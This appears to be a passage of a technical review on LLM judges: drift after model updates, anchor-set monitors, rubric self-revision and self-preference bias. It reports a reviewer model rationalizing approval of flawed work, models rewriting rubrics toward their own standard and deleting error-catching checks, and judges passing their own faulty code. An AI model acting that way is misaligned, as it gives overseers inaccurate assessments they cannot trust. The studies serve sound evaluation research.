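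Refusing to change the standard can also cause errors. One participant in the 2024 study twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers have a better solution. When they meet common mistakes they hadn't planned for, they update the rubric and regrade. For an LLM judge, this means recording which version of the rubric produced each grade, and regrading the human examples whenever the criteria change. Otherwise the team will calibrate its judge on grades that follow different standards. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria, which seems a sensible minimum.

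### The judge changes while the rubric stays the same

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested LLM judges with methods that exam boards use to check human markers. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points.

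The judges' correlations with the human scores barely showed this, because a constant difference in level does not affect a correlation. All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Llama 3.3.

Trained human raters differ much less than LLM judges do. On a second set of 1,400 English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 LLM judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Because a range across eleven judges will be wider than a gap between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the LLM judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

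The same study shows what happens when a newer model replaces an older one. The rubric and the Brazilian essays stayed the same.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

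The largest shift is 13% of the scale. The shifts have no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't predict the next change from the last one. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its average would have fallen by 133 points without any change in the students' writing. All of the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of each shift may come from the platform's software rather than the model.

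### A small set of essays as an alarm

The cheapest way to detect such a shift is to have both versions score the same work. The test looks at each essay's change in score and asks whether the average change is larger than chance would produce:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average change, $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes, and $m$ is the number of essays. Sunkavalli estimated that, with 20 essays, this test would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. It would raise a false alarm in about 5% of cases.

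A set of 20 essays tended to miss the 19-point shift between the two versions of Opus. The standard deviations in the study ranged from 47 to 104 points. Even with a standard deviation of 47, 20 essays give a $t$ of 1.8, just short of the 2.1 needed for significance, while 100 essays give 4.0. The size of the set should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would affect a decision. A change of 19 points in 1,000 hardly matters for general feedback, but it could matter a lot near a pass mark.

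A team can also use human scores on the same essays to correct the new judge, by subtracting its average error. Doing this with 100 essays cut the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160, and ten essays were enough to cut it to 167. Scoring repeatedly with the same judge makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the average error.

The remaining 160 points are disagreement about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally failed 56% of all the essays when the human score was a pass. After the correction, that fell to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% when the human score was a fail, so the two still disagreed on whether about a quarter of the essays should pass. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and also contain errors.

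A correction that works for one rubric may also not work for another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed much the same, but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably. A team therefore needs to remeasure the offset whenever it changes the prompt.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed generator

Comparing two versions of a judge works when a team knows that the judge may have changed, but providers can update a model or its instructions without notice. Scores may then fall because the judge became stricter or because the generator's output got worse. A team that picks the wrong explanation may undo a good change to its generator or ignore a real decline in quality.

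Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell whether the judge or the generator has changed. People grade the anchors before monitoring starts. The judge then grades new work as usual, but after every few items it also regrades one anchor chosen at random. The anchors are old work, so a worse generator can't affect them. If the judge's scores on them move away from the human grades, the judge has changed.

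It is hard to decide when the anchors have moved enough to count as a shift. Teams often compare the most recent scores with the old average after each new item, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. That rate applies to a single test, so repeating the test hundreds of times makes a false alarm much more likely. In Li's simulations, this method raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

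Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a tally of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by an amount that depends on the judge's latest error. For a judge that might have become stricter, the tally after $n$ anchors is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(q - g_i)\bigr)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the original judge's average gap. The monitor sets the stake, $\lambda_i$, from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the tally doesn't tend to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

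Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the original judge averaged 0.1 above the human grades, which rescales to a $q$ of 0.55. The updated judge averages 0.1 below them, which rescales to 0.45. With a constant stake of 1 and no random variation, each anchor multiplies the tally by 1.10, so the tally passes 100 at the 49th anchor. If one anchor follows every five new items, that takes about 245 new items. A second tally, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

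A similar monitor detects falling scores on new work. An alarm from that monitor alone is taken to mean that the generator has got worse. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm, this is taken to mean that the judge has changed. The delay is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers scores on new work, which may trigger the new-work alarm before enough anchors have been graded.

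Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, using 200 anchors and regrading one for every five items graded. For the first change of judge, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the generator, but this was partly guaranteed because a more lenient judge can't make scores fall.

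In a harder test, the judge model stayed the same but its scoring prompt became stricter. With a delay of 300 items, the method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. In half of these runs, the generator had also got worse. The rule reports only the judge in such cases because a changed judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about anything else. The team has to recalibrate the judge before checking the generator again.

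Too few anchors can be worse than none. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the generator in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. It is also slow, needing a median of about 500 items to detect the more lenient Gemini judge on chatbot answers. That may suit a product that handles thousands of conversations a day, but Anthropic's design loop ran for only 5 to 15 rounds. A team with a loop that short would do better to regrade its whole anchor set before each run.

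### How much the rubric's text matters

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when grading seems too harsh or too lenient, teams are too quick to blame the judge and should check the rubric first.

Their main test used reports on computer security. An agent inspects the settings of a fictional company's cloud system and reports the weaknesses it finds. The researchers built 12 systems, planted two weaknesses in each, and wrote 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one. A judge saw the full list of settings, the report and a rubric of yes-or-no checks, and the report passed only if every answer was yes. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

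| Rubric, applied by Sonnet 5.5 | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| No checks, only a request for a verdict | 100% |
| Six checks written by a researcher | 96% |
| Twelve checks written by Opus 5.5 | 4% |
| The eight of these that Opus ranked highest | 2% |

Changing the judge model made little difference. Across the three models, the researcher's checks passed 96% to 100% of correct reports, and the twelve generated checks passed 0% to 4%. Combining the checks into one paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, also changed the results by only a few points.

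The generated checks failed good reports because they required things the task had never asked for. One check required the report to recommend turning off public access to a folder of payroll files, but a correct report had to identify the exposed folder, not say how to fix it. When every check must pass, a few such requirements are enough to fail nearly every report. Allowing one failed check raised the pass rate of a similar generated rubric from 6% to 69%.

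The 100% in the table is not a good result because, without checks, Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a weakness. It had no instruction to look for omissions. The researcher's six checks caught all the flawed reports and failed almost none of the correct ones.

Developers often test a judge by planting faults in good work, so most of their test cases are bad. Such a test would have hidden the problem with one generated rubric, which caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.056, or about 89%. On a balanced set it is 52%, barely better than chance. Teams should therefore report the share of good work passed and the share of bad work caught separately.

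The effect also appeared on data that people had labelled. In RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers and summaries marked for invented content, Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful responses when asked for a plain verdict. With ten generated checks, it passed only 41% of them and caught an extra 7% of the unfaithful ones. Several checks forbade any inference beyond the source, but answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, and the human annotators had accepted it. On SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, the pass rate fell less, from 91% to 77%.

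### Why the two studies disagree about judges

Sunkavalli found gaps of up to 219 points between judges, while Asgari and colleagues found that changing the judge hardly mattered. All the judges in the second study were Claude models of one generation, which probably explains some of the difference. But two successive Sonnet models differed by 133 points on the essays, so judges from one family don't always agree either.

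The form of the question seems to matter more. A judge can give a definite answer on whether a report mentions the payroll folder, but it has to decide for itself what 120 out of 200 for argument means. Asgari and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they replaced the checks with general scales from 1 to 5 and counted only top marks as a pass, Haiku passed 13% of correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

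Specific checks therefore protect a team against changes in the judge only if they leave the judge little to interpret. After a model upgrade, the judge should still grade "The opening hours are visible without scrolling" the same way, but it may grade "The page has a distinct mood" differently, even if that check is phrased as a yes-or-no question.

### What happens when a model reviews the rubric

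Developers often ask a model to check a rubric for ambiguity and gaps. Asgari and colleagues had models do this for four rounds, starting from two different rubrics. They used 36 correct and 72 flawed reports.

The first starting point was the researcher's hand-written rubric, which passed 97% of correct reports. The second was a generated rubric that Opus had revised once after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. Opus had inferred from the labels that advice on fixing problems was optional, and had added an open-ended check on whether the report covered every other real weakness in the settings. This check caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness the rubric's author had not known about.

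| Model and its instructions | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-review | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, free to revise (two runs) | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Sonnet, free to revise | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku, free to revise | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 97–100% | 100% |

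The hand-written rubric became too strict. Opus increased the number of checks that required recommending a fix from one to 13 across the 12 systems. It also added requirements to mention minor problems that the researchers had treated as optional. The instruction to look for gaps may have encouraged this, but the rubric also got worse when Opus had to keep the same number of checks.

The label-taught rubric had the opposite problem. Opus deleted the open-ended check in nearly every system and called it "the vague completeness check" in one note on its changes. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of expected items, so it no longer covered anything unexpected. In several systems, Haiku wrote into the check that there were no further weaknesses, which gave the judge the answer.

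All three models were moving the rubric towards their own standard for a good report. That standard was sensible, since many clients would want advice on fixing a security problem, but it wasn't the one the researchers had set.

The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, the annotators' examples had taught Opus to ignore small errors in minor details, which raised the share of faithful responses it passed from 43% to 71%. One round of self-review removed that exemption, and the share fell to 46%. On SummEdits, one round reduced the share from 78% to 55%.

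Opus's own tests didn't reveal that the rubric was failing 94% of the researchers' correct reports. Opus wrote sample reports with intended verdicts, and a judge using the rubric agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts in every round. The tests missed the problem because Opus had put advice on fixes into every sample it meant to pass. One revision using the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to more than 80%.

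### Credit and blame for each check

To find out which checks were useful, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are the checks and the result is a failed page. If the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first check that the page fails. Each failed check is equally likely to come first, so if a page fails $k$ checks, each of them gets $1/k$ of the credit and the other checks get none.

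A check gets credit for its share in failing bad work and blame for its share in failing good work. The table applies the paper's small example to five invented bakery pages and four checks: a working order button, visible opening hours, a photograph of the bakery's own bread, and a customer testimonial.

| Page | Human verdict | Failed checks | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Button | 1 |
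| 2 | Bad | Button, hours | 1/2 |
| 3 | Bad | Hours, photograph, testimonial | 1/3 |
| 4 | Good | Testimonial | 1 |
| 5 | Good | None | – |

The button check has 1.5 points of credit, and without it page 1 would pass, because that page fails no other check. The hours check has 0.83 points of credit and the photograph check has 0.33, but deleting either one alone would change no verdict. The testimonial check has 0.33 points of credit and 1 point of blame. Without it, page 4 would pass, as it should, and page 3 would still fail. The team should delete the testimonial check and then recalculate, because page 3 would then fail only the hours and photograph checks, and at least one of them must be kept for that page to fail.

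The calculation uses answers that the judge has already given, so it needs almost no extra computation. It showed that self-review had been deleting the wrong checks. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted from the security rubrics, 78 had each been the only one to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had ever contributed to failing a correct report.

### A gate on revisions

Asgari and colleagues propose requiring changes to a rubric to pass tests, as software teams do for changes to shared code. They tried several kinds of tests for accepting or rejecting a model's changes to the rubric.

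The simplest safeguard is a regression test, which rejects a whole revision if the new rubric does noticeably worse on labelled examples, so it can't detect damage that those examples don't show. It rejected all the revisions in 9 of 10 series. In the remaining series, it accepted a revision that changed no verdicts on the labelled examples but reduced the share of correct reports passed on the other security systems from 96% to 71%.

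Another gate assigns credit and blame to individual checks. It stops the models from deleting a check that is the only one to catch some piece of bad work, and from adding a check that fails good work. This kept the rubrics from becoming too strict, but the models could still delete the open-ended check on omissions, because a check for a rare fault will often look useless. Each system had only one labelled report with an unforeseen omission, and the researchers left out each report's label when testing the rubric on that report, so there was no evidence that the check was useful.

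The researchers therefore combined these rules with a freeze that stops a model from deleting or rewriting any check that came from a person or from human labels. The combined gate kept 9 of 10 series within 5 percentage points of their starting quality, measured on systems that hadn't supplied the labels for the regression test. In the other series, the software treated a reworded version of an old check as a new check and accepted it. On RAGTruth, the gate kept the rubric at its original 71%. On SummEdits, it prevented only about half of the loss, because much of what had been learned from the labels was in clauses inside longer checks that were not fully frozen.

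### What may carry over to matters of taste

All of these experiments used tasks with right answers. A security report either mentions the exposed folder or doesn't, and people can check a summary against its source. The researchers also used only Claude models to write, revise and apply the rubrics, and other models might add different requirements. Nobody has run the same experiments on design or fiction, so what follows is inference.

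The damage from unnecessary checks should carry over, since it depends only on how the checks combine. The effects of self-review could well be worse. On the security task, a careful reader could compare the new requirements with the brief and see that they didn't belong. If a model adds "The page uses generous white space" to a design rubric, the addition is harder to catch because it sounds like good advice and no fact contradicts it.

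Checks of taste also tend to be vague, and Opus gave vagueness as its reason for deleting the most valuable check in the security rubric. A model asked to tidy a design rubric might replace "The page has a distinct mood" with limits on colours and typefaces. The limits would be easier to apply, but a page could meet them without having any mood.

The small effect of changing the judge probably won't carry over, for the reasons given above. The gate would also need looser rules. It blocks any new check that fails even one piece of good work, which makes sense when the labels are certain. But two professional designers agreed on only about 62% of choices between app screens, so one may reject a page that another calls good. A useful check that fails 5% of good pages also has only a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of passing all 20 good pages in a set. For taste, a team could let a new check fail a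 small share of good pages and leave out examples on which its raters are evenly split.

### Fixing the standard, and when to change it

The simplest protection against a changing judge is pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of whichever one the provider currently offers under a general name. Pinning works only while the provider keeps that version available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like the one the study used, after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones. A team should therefore have the old judge grade the whole anchor set while that version is still available. If the model has downloadable weights, the team can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy.

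The rubric can also be kept from changing. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a written rubric into a detailed checklist once, then lock the checklist and reuse it for every piece of work. The system stores the checklist with a hash, a short code computed from its text, so later edits can be detected. The judge must support its answers with evidence from the work, and a formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the answers into a final score.

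On one set of student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The simpler method in that comparison had no access to the 200 examples, so the figures alone don't show how much the locked checklist contributed. With the smallest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the system did worse than a simpler checklist method on summaries. All of the judges were 2024 models. Locking the rubric also doesn't keep the judge from changing, and Sunkavalli's largest shifts occurred with the rubric unchanged.

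Regrading anchors is cheap for text. Sunkavalli's study used more than 110,000 model calls, which cost about $460 in total, or less than half a cent each. Regrading costs far more when the reviewer agent has to operate a program. Anthropic's inspections of the music program cost about $3.50 each, so regrading 20 such anchors would cost about $70. The human grades will probably be the largest expense.

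All of these measures depend on the old standard still being right. Anthropic's rule against purple gradients will become useless if generators stop producing them, and it will fail good work if designers start to like them again. A judge using a frozen rubric will keep applying last year's taste, even if generators haven't learned to exploit the rubric. Anchors can become outdated too. If a new judge is closer to current taste than the old human grades are, Li's method will correctly report that the judge has changed, but the change is easy to mistake for a fault. Li recommends having people regrade the anchors from time to time.

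Regrading the anchors also helps identify what has changed. If the current judge scores them differently from before using the old rubric, the judge has changed. If the same judge scores them differently using a new rubric, the new text has moved the standard. If the people who graded the anchors a year ago grade them differently now, without seeing their earlier grades, their taste may have changed, or they may be inconsistent. Some of them should grade a few anchors twice within the same week to show how much their grades vary when nothing has changed.

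Before switching to a new standard, a team should grade one set of work under both the old and new versions. Otherwise, it can't tell whether later scores are higher because the work improved or because the standard changed.

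## When a model approves its own work

A reviewer agent can apply a rubric consistently over time and still be too lenient toward one generator, most likely one that runs on the same model as the reviewer. Self-approval means that a model, or a reviewer that isn't independent of it, accepts the model's work, though a reviewer can be more or less independent.

| Reviewer | Independence it has lost |
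|---|---|
| The same agent in the same session | It has already committed itself to the work and still has its reasons for every choice in front of it |
| The same model in a fresh session | It starts without those reasons, but has the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits of style |
| Another model from the same family | It is a separate model, but similar data and methods shaped it |
| An unrelated model with similar taste | It owes nothing to the generator's developer, but likes the kind of work that language models produce |

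The effect of sharing a session is easy to isolate because the work can stay the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions and code patches, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one where a user presented them. Models were more lenient in the original conversation, especially towards incorrect code. In a new conversation, they rated a correct patch higher than an incorrect one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

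Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the leniency. Models were also much less lenient toward work by other models or by people. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by others, which makes a same-session reviewer look more reliable than it will be on work it has just produced.

Anthropic's harness belongs in the second row of the table. It used Claude Opus 4.5 throughout, so the reviewer was a fresh session of the same model as the generator. The reviewer found real problems and then rationalized approving the work. It had also agreed on the contract with the generator, so it had helped set the standard it applied.

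### The self-preference ratio

A lenient reviewer isn't necessarily biased towards its own model, since it may be equally lenient towards everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate the two by looking only at criteria that a piece of work really fails. They calculate how often the judge wrongly passes such criteria in its own work, and divide this by the average rate for models from other families:

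$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

Suppose people find 100 failed checks in bakery pages made by the judge's own model, and the judge passes 30 of them. In pages by unrelated models, it passes 20 of 100 failed checks. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.20, or 1.5, so the judge is 50% more likely to overlook a failure when its own model made the page. If it passed 30 out of 100 in both groups, it would overlook more failures in other models' pages, but its ratio would be 1. A ratio below 1 means the judge is stricter with its own model's pages.

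A team can measure this for its own reviewer, but it needs many failures. With 100 failures in each group, the 10-point gap in the example has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. With about 150 in each group, the same gap would be barely statistically significant.

### Results on code

Pombal and colleagues first used tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and each model then judged whether every solution would pass each hidden test. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. The table shows five of the twelve judges.

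| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio and is also the most accurate judge. Its own code failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures (38.0%), too few to have much effect on its overall accuracy. Its ratio is high largely because it made very few mistakes about other models' code. If it had passed 16.6% of unrelated failures, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its ratio would have been only 2.3.

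The ratio alone is therefore a poor way to choose a judge. Llama 4 Scout looks almost unbiased at 1.17, yet it passed about four in five of its own failures. Qwen 3 235B passed few failures of any kind, but its accuracy was 65%, so it must have rejected a lot of correct code. The two rates behind the ratio and the share of good work that the judge rejects are more useful measures.

Self-preference was much weaker on simpler criteria, such as the requirement that a text contain no commas in IFEval, a test of following instructions. The ratios on IFEval ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it was based on only 7 wrongly passed criteria out of 32.

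On IFEval, self-preference was also considerably stronger in pairwise grading, where the judge's own answer appeared next to another model's, than when the judge checked criteria one at a time. The bias matters most for a team choosing between generators. In a revision loop, every draft comes from the same generator, so the bias raises the scores of all the drafts and mainly affects whether they pass.

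### Results on medical answers

HealthBench involves more subjective judgment. Its 5,000 medical conversations come with more than 48,000 human-written criteria, ranging from factual accuracy to tone. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, but it was only 1.54. Six judges were below 1: both Llama models (0.71 and 0.80), both Claude models (0.90 and 0.93), Qwen 3 4B (0.96) and gpt-oss-120B (just under 1 before rounding). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B, the difference from 1 could be chance.

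Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each judge shifted models' total scores, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, raised its own score by almost 11 points out of 100 and lowered GPT-5's by more than 12. GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6 points, which can be enough to decide which of two leading models comes first. The other ten judges shifted their own scores less, by between −2.1 and +2.6 points, and five of them lowered theirs.

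These figures depend on what counts as the right verdict. HealthBench has no answer key for new responses, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. This hides some self-preference, because each judge's own family has a vote. If that family's voter wrongly passes its own family's work and two others agree, the mistake counts as the right verdict. When the researchers left the judge's family out of the vote, gpt-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama and Claude ratios barely changed.

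A majority vote can't reveal a preference that all five judges share. It could also exaggerate self-preference. If GPT-5 rightly credits a point in its own work that most of the panel misread, the comparison counts this as GPT-5 overrating itself.

Self-preference was stronger on some kinds of criteria than on others. Negative criteria describe a fault, such as "Is overly verbose", and a judge favours its own work by missing the fault. Self-preference was only slightly stronger on these, with the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict about 8% higher. For criteria under the theme of communication, the odds were about 6.5 times as high, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 38. A separate group of criteria for communication quality showed no extra self-preference, so it is too early to conclude that models are especially biased about style.

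### Newer models and a different measure

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found self-preference in all of them. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

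| Judge | Places higher than the other judges put its answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Its score for its own answer, compared with the other judges' (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

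The three measures can give opposite impressions of the same judge. The eight judges together ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first 69% of the time, so it was not necessarily showing extreme bias when it ranked its own answer above almost every rival. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them but ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it scored everyone's answers severely. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely ranked its own weak answers above its rivals' answers, but it still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

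The rubric wasn't the cause. The average was 1.26 places on 100 sampled questions when the judges ranked the answers without written criteria. The average was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The planned check by doctors is incomplete, so it is unclear whether doctors would agree with the judge or with the rest of the panel.

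### When a model is right to prefer its own work

A strong model often writes the better answer, so a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore count only cases in which a judge prefers its own answer although the other one is better. They argue that even these cases don't prove self-preference. A model that got a question wrong probably finds that question hard, and may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, regardless of who wrote them.

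One test replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses both equally often, authorship doesn't explain its mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers 35.2%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own 62.0% and others' about 43%, so it did prefer its own answers, though by much less than the 62.0% alone suggests.

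Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared in this way, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The reduction was 99% for mathematics, 79% for open-ended instructions and 68% for truthfulness. More real self-preference may remain where quality is harder to define, although other LLMs decided which answer was better on open-ended tasks, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior news summaries over their own. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

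Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5's ratio of 20. They looked only at tests that both GPT-5's code and another model's code had failed, which left 209 tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 247 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 was still 5 times as likely to pass its own failed code as Claude's, and 12 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen's. Test difficulty therefore explains only part of the ratio. Some of the rest may arise because a strong programmer's bugs are harder to spot, even on the same test.

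The objection to the word "self-preference" is a good one, but it gives little reassurance to a team that uses the same model as generator and reviewer. Roytburg and colleagues argue that a judge is unreliable on questions it can't answer itself, and the generator will produce bad work on those same questions. The reviewer can therefore have a ratio of 1 and still be least reliable on the work that most needs review. A model from another family can be useful without being fairer, as long as it fails on different questions.

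### A taste that models share

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no detectable preference among models for their own writing. The data came from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models and a person each described the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between a model's description and the person's.

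Żatuchin arranged the results in a grid with writers as rows and judges as columns, which put each model's judgments of its own text on the diagonal. For products, judges chose their own model's description over the human-written one 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' descriptions over it 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points after adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an advantage at least as large.

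The preference for model-written text in general was much larger. The five LLM judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time.

This is evidence against a large own-model preference, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 3.4 points, and the results are compatible with an advantage of up to about 4 points. The five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, a business affected by whether models share the same taste.

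Żatuchin's findings differ from those of Ansari and colleagues partly because the judges made different comparisons. In Żatuchin's data, every choice was between a model and a person, and the large difference between the two may have hidden any smaller difference between models. Ansari and colleagues' judges compared eight answers, all from models. Newer models may also have more distinct styles, though neither study tested this.

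Other results are also mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle risks to children, uses three leading models as judges and also grades those models' responses. It reports no strong tendency for judges to grade their own model family more leniently. Yang and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, and found that eight preferred their own answers and nine preferred the other model's. Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a team shouldn't assume that its reviewer has it or that it doesn't.

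### Recognition, style or taste

One explanation for self-preference is that a model recognises its own work. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that recognition varied greatly with the kind of text and how they worded the question. Models also tended to claim whichever text they rated as better. They were good at identifying their own text when it was paired with a weaker model's, but often did worse than chance when it was paired with a stronger model's.

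In Pombal and colleagues' study, nine open models had an overall ratio of 1.88 on code that they identified as their own, and 0.72 on their own code that they failed to identify. Recognizing the code might have made them lenient. But a judge that misses the bug in a program will pass the program and also be more inclined to claim it, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

Training experiments show that teaching a model to identify text as its own can make it prefer that text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to pick out its own text, and it then ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before. When they trained it to claim a Qwen model's text, it ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher. The results were weaker for a second model, and a third mostly ranked its own answers lower after training.

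Recognition seems unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference in ordinary judges. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names on 200 of their questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If judges favoured answers because they identified them as their own, the names should have strengthened the effect, unless the judges already recognised every answer. St. Amand and colleagues' results suggest that recognition is much less reliable than that.

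Familiar style is a better-supported explanation for why models prefer their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge preferred its own answers with how often three outside models preferred them. In a second test, one of the three, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in the same style, leaving the other two as the outside judges. The gap between the judge's preference and theirs fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The rewriting mostly left the content alone, so more than half of the preference in these two cases depended on the wording. These are old models, and the outside judges agreed with people on only 74% of a sample of 100 pairs.

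But style doesn't explain everything. One common measure of familiarity is how predictable a text is to the judge. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable quarter of the code, the open models still had an overall ratio of 1.48. For code, a shared misunderstanding of the problem seems at least as likely an explanation as a shared style.

Models learn from similar text, so they write somewhat alike and reward similar writing, and models from the same developer are even more alike. This shared taste accounts for leniency towards every model's work, not just the judge's own. A judge's preference for familiar style may be a narrower form of it. Shared taste may also explain LLM judges' preference for AI-written stories, which a later section covers.

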